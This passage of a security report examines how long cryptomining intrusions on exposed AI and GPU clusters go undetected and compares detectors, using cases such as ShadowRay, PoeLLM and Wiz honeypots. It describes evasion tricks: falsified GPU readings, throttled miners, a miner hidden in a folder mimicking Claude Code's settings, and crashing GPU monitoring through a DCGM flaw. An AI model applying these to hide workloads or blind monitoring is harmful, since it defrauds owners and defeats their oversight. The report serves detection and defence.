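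Dwell time runs from an intruder's first access to detection by the victim or a third party. Suppose attackers begin scanning for open Ray dashboards on 1 October, a laboratory opens its dashboard on 1 January, the attackers get in on 1 March, and the laboratory finds their miner on 11 March. The dwell time is ten days, although the campaign has lasted more than five months and the exposure ten weeks. The occupation can last longer than the dwell time, because the laboratory still has to remove the intruder after detection.

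### What the documented cases measured

| Case | What the duration covers | Length | Evidence | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2018 | Occupation | Unknown | Miner already running when found | RedLock |
| University of Bath, 2020 | Occupation | About 8 days | Start date that the university assumed; date of first warning | The university, after an emailed warning |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Exposure of one address, or use of one attacker's server | Almost 7 months | Old internet scans | Oligo Security |
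| One miner in ShadowRay, 2024 | Occupation | At most 34 days | Miner's start date; date of Oligo's report | Oligo Security |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–25 | Campaign | Possibly 14 months | No precisely dated event before November 2025 | Oligo Security |
| One reverse shell in ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Part of an occupation | 22 hours | Observed on a hijacked cluster | Oligo Security |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | Campaign | Almost 6 months | First version of the poem, 13 April; public report, 7 October | Black Lotus Labs |

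The assumed duration can change an estimate of diverted compute several hundredfold. If the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers mined on eight GPUs, they would have diverted 176 accelerator-hours in 22 hours and about 82,000 in fourteen months.

The 22 hours that the attackers' shell had been open do not cover the whole intrusion. Lumelsky and Elbaz noted the shell's age while watching the attackers' programs run, so it may have stayed open longer. Closing it would not have removed the attackers, because they had other ways back in.

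The length of the PoeLLM campaign does not show how long any one server was compromised. Some of the 3,400 servers could have been mining since May and others for an afternoon. By Markovic's account, researchers noticed the campaign about a month after the first wide scans, and detection could easily have taken longer. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that many of the attackers' control servers never appeared in the tools that security companies use to share warnings. An owner who checked outgoing connections against those warnings would have missed these servers.

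Bath's eight days are the closest figure to a dwell time that any victim has published. But the assumed start date may be too early, and there is little evidence that anyone mined there. The table has no case of GPU mining on a machine-learning cluster with both a start date and a detection date.

### Which intrusions become public

Researchers usually find intrusions that are still running, so they are more likely to find long ones. Suppose attackers break into ten clusters every day. Nine of the owners remove the attackers after one day, and the tenth does so after 30 days. On any given day, 9 short intrusions and 30 long ones are under way. A researcher who examines all 39 will find that 77% are long, although only 10% of the intrusions that begin each day are.

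The researcher also sees each occupation partway through. On average, the long ones have lasted 15 days so far and the short ones half a day, so the overall average is about 12 days, compared with a true average length of 3.9 days. But if every occupation lasted 30 days, the researcher would see an average of 15, half the true length. An average taken from a snapshot can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how much the occupations vary in length.

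The public record is short of intrusions that were caught quickly, because owners who find a miner within an hour have little reason to publish anything. It is also short of intrusions that owners never detected and so could not report. Nobody knows which group is larger.

Rival attackers, like those in ShadowRay 2.0, also make intrusions harder to date. When one group evicts another, the cluster remains compromised. If an investigator finds only the latest miner, installed a day earlier, the intrusion will appear to be a day old even though attackers may have been using the cluster for months.

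Old logs could show how long an intrusion lasted if owners kept them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes spies who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90. If the owner of a hijacked cluster had the same policy, and the miner was already running when the surviving logs began, the owner could establish only that it had been there for at least 90 days.

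### Comparison with other intrusions

The usual benchmark for dwell time comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans infiltrated companies as IT workers.

Mandiant's figures come from its consultants' investigations of targeted attacks. Most of the mining described so far was opportunistic, using whatever clusters were open, and an owner who finds mining software may not think it worth hiring a consultant. The 14-day figure is therefore included for comparison, not as an estimate of how long mining goes undetected.

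Mining could plausibly take more or less time to detect than other intrusions. It is easier to notice than espionage because it keeps processors busy day and night. But miners have no reason to announce themselves, whereas ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid. In Mandiant's cases, the attackers told the victim about 14% of all intrusions and 44% of those involving ransomware. Victims detected 52% of all intrusions themselves, and outsiders reported the other 34%. Outsiders were the first to notice nearly all the mining cases in the table, partly because outsiders wrote most of the reports.

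A cloud provider could calculate a better figure for mining from its own records, which may show when a customer's machine first contacted a mining pool and when the customer shut the machine down. No provider appears to have published such a figure. In Microsoft's account of the April 2020 Kubernetes attack, two hours is how long the attacker took to deploy the miner, not how long it ran.

### How soon attackers arrive

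If attackers find an open service quickly, they could occupy it for almost as long as it stays exposed. Honeypot data suggest that the first visitors arrive quickly. Pillar Security described a marketplace operation that tested servers within hours of finding them, and each honeypot in the OllamaDrama experiment recorded an interaction every 100 seconds on average.

Most of these visitors did no harm. Between February and June 2026, honeypots run by Zenity Labs received tens of thousands of requests that only checked whether a server was running, which models it had and what other programs could do with it. Some visitors to honeypots are probably not criminals. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that GreyNoise attributed one campaign, which came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, to researchers or bug bounty hunters. A server can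 therefore be probed long before anyone installs a miner on it.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* offers better evidence about mining. Wiz ran honeypots for LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents, and intruders installed miners on more than one of them. On LiteLLM, they misused a function that tests connections to outside tools. Their program started the miner, deleted the files it had used and returned the answer LiteLLM expected, so the test appeared to succeed. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, an intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An administrator of an AI server would probably overlook that folder.

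Wiz advises owners to treat any AI service exposed to the internet without a login as compromised. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, but the study does not show that every such service has been compromised. It gives neither the number of attacks nor the time before the first one.

Attackers also react quickly to new flaws. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers made nearly 10,000 attempts on honeypots and exploited one serious flaw within days.

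Aqua Security's search for open Kubernetes clusters found real victims, which supports the honeypot evidence. Attackers had breached most of the clusters even though most were open only briefly, so they must have got into some within hours of their opening. Closing a cluster quickly therefore doesn't prove that nobody got in.

### What an owner might notice

The most obvious sign of a miner is a GPU that is busy when nobody has given it any work, but on a cluster that trains models around the clock, the GPUs are supposed to be busy. Shared machines can also produce false alarms. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports that some early attempts to measure an idle GPU on a university cluster showed 99% utilisation because other people's jobs were running on it. A reading of 0% doesn't rule out a miner, because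 intruders can fake it, as SANSAR's did.

Alarms for CPU load often depend on a threshold, and an attacker can stay below it by throttling the miner, as the intruder on Akamai's honeypot did. *CryptoGuard* (2025) notes that administrators of large clouds often have to search by hand through many machines, each running many harmless programs. Its detector first picks out machines whose programs make an unusual mix of requests to the operating system, then examines individual programs on those machines. The counts of these requests come from the machines themselves, so an intruder who controlled the operating system might be able to falsify them.

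Bills can reveal an attacker who rents new machines on the victim's account. They are much less useful when the attacker mines on a machine the victim already rents, because the hourly price is usually the same whether the GPUs are busy or idle. Owners who buy their hardware pay for the extra electricity, but it may be a small part of their total bill. Eight H100s drawing 700 watts each around the clock would use about 4,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost about $400 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A monthly bill can also arrive weeks after the mining began.

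Complaints about slow or failed jobs are harder for an attacker to suppress. Some attacks give users good reason to complain. The ShadowRay 2.0 groups killed owners' work, and the ComfyUI malware could lock owners out of their GPUs. But jobs also fail for many ordinary reasons, so users of a busy cluster may blame each other or their own code. If the cluster is idle, there may be nobody to complain.

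### Evidence from outside the hijacked machine

A power meter outside the server can expose falsified readings like SANSAR's, which total at most 1.6 kilowatts for eight GPUs. If each GPU were really drawing 500 watts, the meter would record at least 2.4 kilowatts more than those readings could explain. But someone has to compare the two figures, and different people may be responsible for electricity meters and GPU dashboards.

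The comparison is more useful with the scheduler's records of which job had which GPUs and when. If an intruder starts a miner directly on a node, the records will show that node as free while the meter shows a heavy load. If the intruder submits the miner as an ordinary job, it will appear in the records, as the attackers' jobs did in Ray's job history, and the owner can look for jobs that nobody recognises. The records need to be on a machine that the intruder does not control, because an attacker with administrator rights on a Ray cluster's head node might be able to change the job history there.

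Network records have worked best for detection so far. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic from ROME, and Darktrace noticed a LiteLLM gateway connecting repeatedly to a mining pool. A miner usually keeps a long-lived connection to the pool, through which it receives tasks and returns results. Checking traffic against lists of known pools catches careless attackers but would miss a private pool like the one in the Tesla case. Inspecting the messages fails when attackers encrypt them, as in ShadowRay 2.0.

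Encryption hides the contents of mining messages but not their approximate size and timing. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for the messages' repetitive pattern. It then checks the address at the other end of each suspicious connection, for example by contacting it to see whether it behaves like a mining pool. During ten months on a university's 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection, the detector found mining connections to 105 pools before the commercial systems on the same network did, and 17.6% of them were encrypted. The automatic checks removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms.

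The result is strong because the test ran on a real network over a long period. But nobody knew the total amount of mining, so Xi and colleagues could not calculate what share they had missed. The number of pools also doesn't measure how many machines were hijacked, since some of the miners may have been students using their own computers.

### How well GPU mining detectors work

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes a detector that uses readings from NVIDIA's status tool to look for a program that uses most of the GPU and nearly all of its memory, with little variation over time. Tanana chose the thresholds using three configurations of XMRig on one consumer graphics card, then tested the detector on ten more configurations and five legitimate programs.

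The detector caught eight of the ten miners and missed two that kept changing their load between 60% and 90%. It also flagged one of the five legitimate programs, a benchmark that pushes the GPU hard. These samples are too small to give reliable error rates, and none of the five legitimate programs was an AI training job. Tanana says it is unclear whether the method would work on a GPU that is also training a model. A rule that expects a miner to fill the GPU's memory would also miss the Pearl mining program on a large card, because Pearl needs so little memory.

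*Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, 2023) reported better results with similar information. According to Tanana, the paper found that CPU measurements were not enough to detect GPU mining, and reached a detection rate of 99.86% by adding the GPU's temperature, fan speed, power, memory use and utilisation. However, an altered library like SANSAR's could falsify several of those readings before they reached the detector.

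*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem by using a magnetic sensor, costing about $3, attached to the outside of a computer's case. The usual GPU mining algorithms alternate regularly between calculating and reading from memory, which makes the current in the power cables rise and fall. This produces a magnetic signal whose frequency depends on the GPU model. The team recorded more than 23 hours of signals from 14 GPU models and trained a program to tell mining from other work. It detected more than 98% of the mining on average, with a false alarm rate below 0.7%.

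Even that false-alarm rate could be troublesome on a large cluster. If one GPU in 1,000 is mining, testing each GPU once will probably catch the miner but also raise about seven false alarms. Hourly tests would raise many more. The owner would need a second source of evidence, such as network records, to decide which alarms to pursue.

Pearl might also escape this detector, though nobody appears to have tested whether it does. Xiao and colleagues found that the signal disappeared when they removed either the calculations or the memory reads from the mining program. Pearl's miners multiply matrices, as AI programs do, so their magnetic signal may look more like that of AI training than that of older kinds of mining.

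Measuring the current in more detail might help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer GPU related to the H100, and took ten million measurements a second. From five-second recordings, a program could tell with 97% accuracy whether the GPU was training a language model, using one to answer questions, or doing something else. The program had not been trained on data from the tested models.

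The study's purpose was to check whether AI companies comply with agreements, not to find miners. But the owner of a cluster reserved for training could treat any other kind of work as a reason to investigate. The method requires a probe on the hardware, which a cloud customer cannot install, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on only one GPU.

Benda and colleagues propose a simpler warning sign: a GPU that draws extra power while its reported utilisation is 0%. In their tests, an NVIDIA L40S running an imitation miner drew 87 watts at 0% utilisation, compared with 45 watts when idle and 349 during training. But the imitation miner was a modified version of their training test, not real mining software. The GPU also showed 0% utilisation and high clock speeds when running a model that answered questions, and they could tell the two workloads apart only by using other readings, such as the amount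 of data moving between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

### A flaw that let outsiders crash GPU monitoring

SANSAR's developers needed administrator rights to falsify GPU readings. In 2026, researchers at Lava found that an outsider could interrupt the readings without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-47483, was in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which collects readings from a server's GPUs and publishes them for dashboards. Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin on 28 July.

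The exporter could also expose some of its debugging functions over the network. An outsider who sent them enough requests could exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it, leaving the owner without current readings. Lava reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified container, so owners had not necessarily made a mistake in their settings, although they had allowed strangers to reach the exporter.

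Between March and May 2026, Lava ran four scans and found more than 2,000 servers that published their readings to the internet without a login. About a quarter also exposed the debugging functions. The servers reported more than 12,000 different GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. Lava valued the GPUs at $100 million, or about $8,300 each, so many must have been cheaper than an H100, although they included H100s, H200s and newer B300s.

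This count of exposed hardware is unusually good because each GPU has its own identification number, so Lava could avoid counting any GPU twice. But only the readings were public, and Markovic does not report that anyone had hijacked the GPUs.

The readings could still help an attacker who had another way in. They show a server's GPU model and how busy the GPU is, so an attacker could choose expensive GPUs that their owners rarely use, where a miner would disturb the fewest jobs. Crashing the exporter would be a clumsier way to hide, since a dashboard that suddenly goes blank may attract attention. It would work best if the owner's alarms respond to high readings but not to missing ones.
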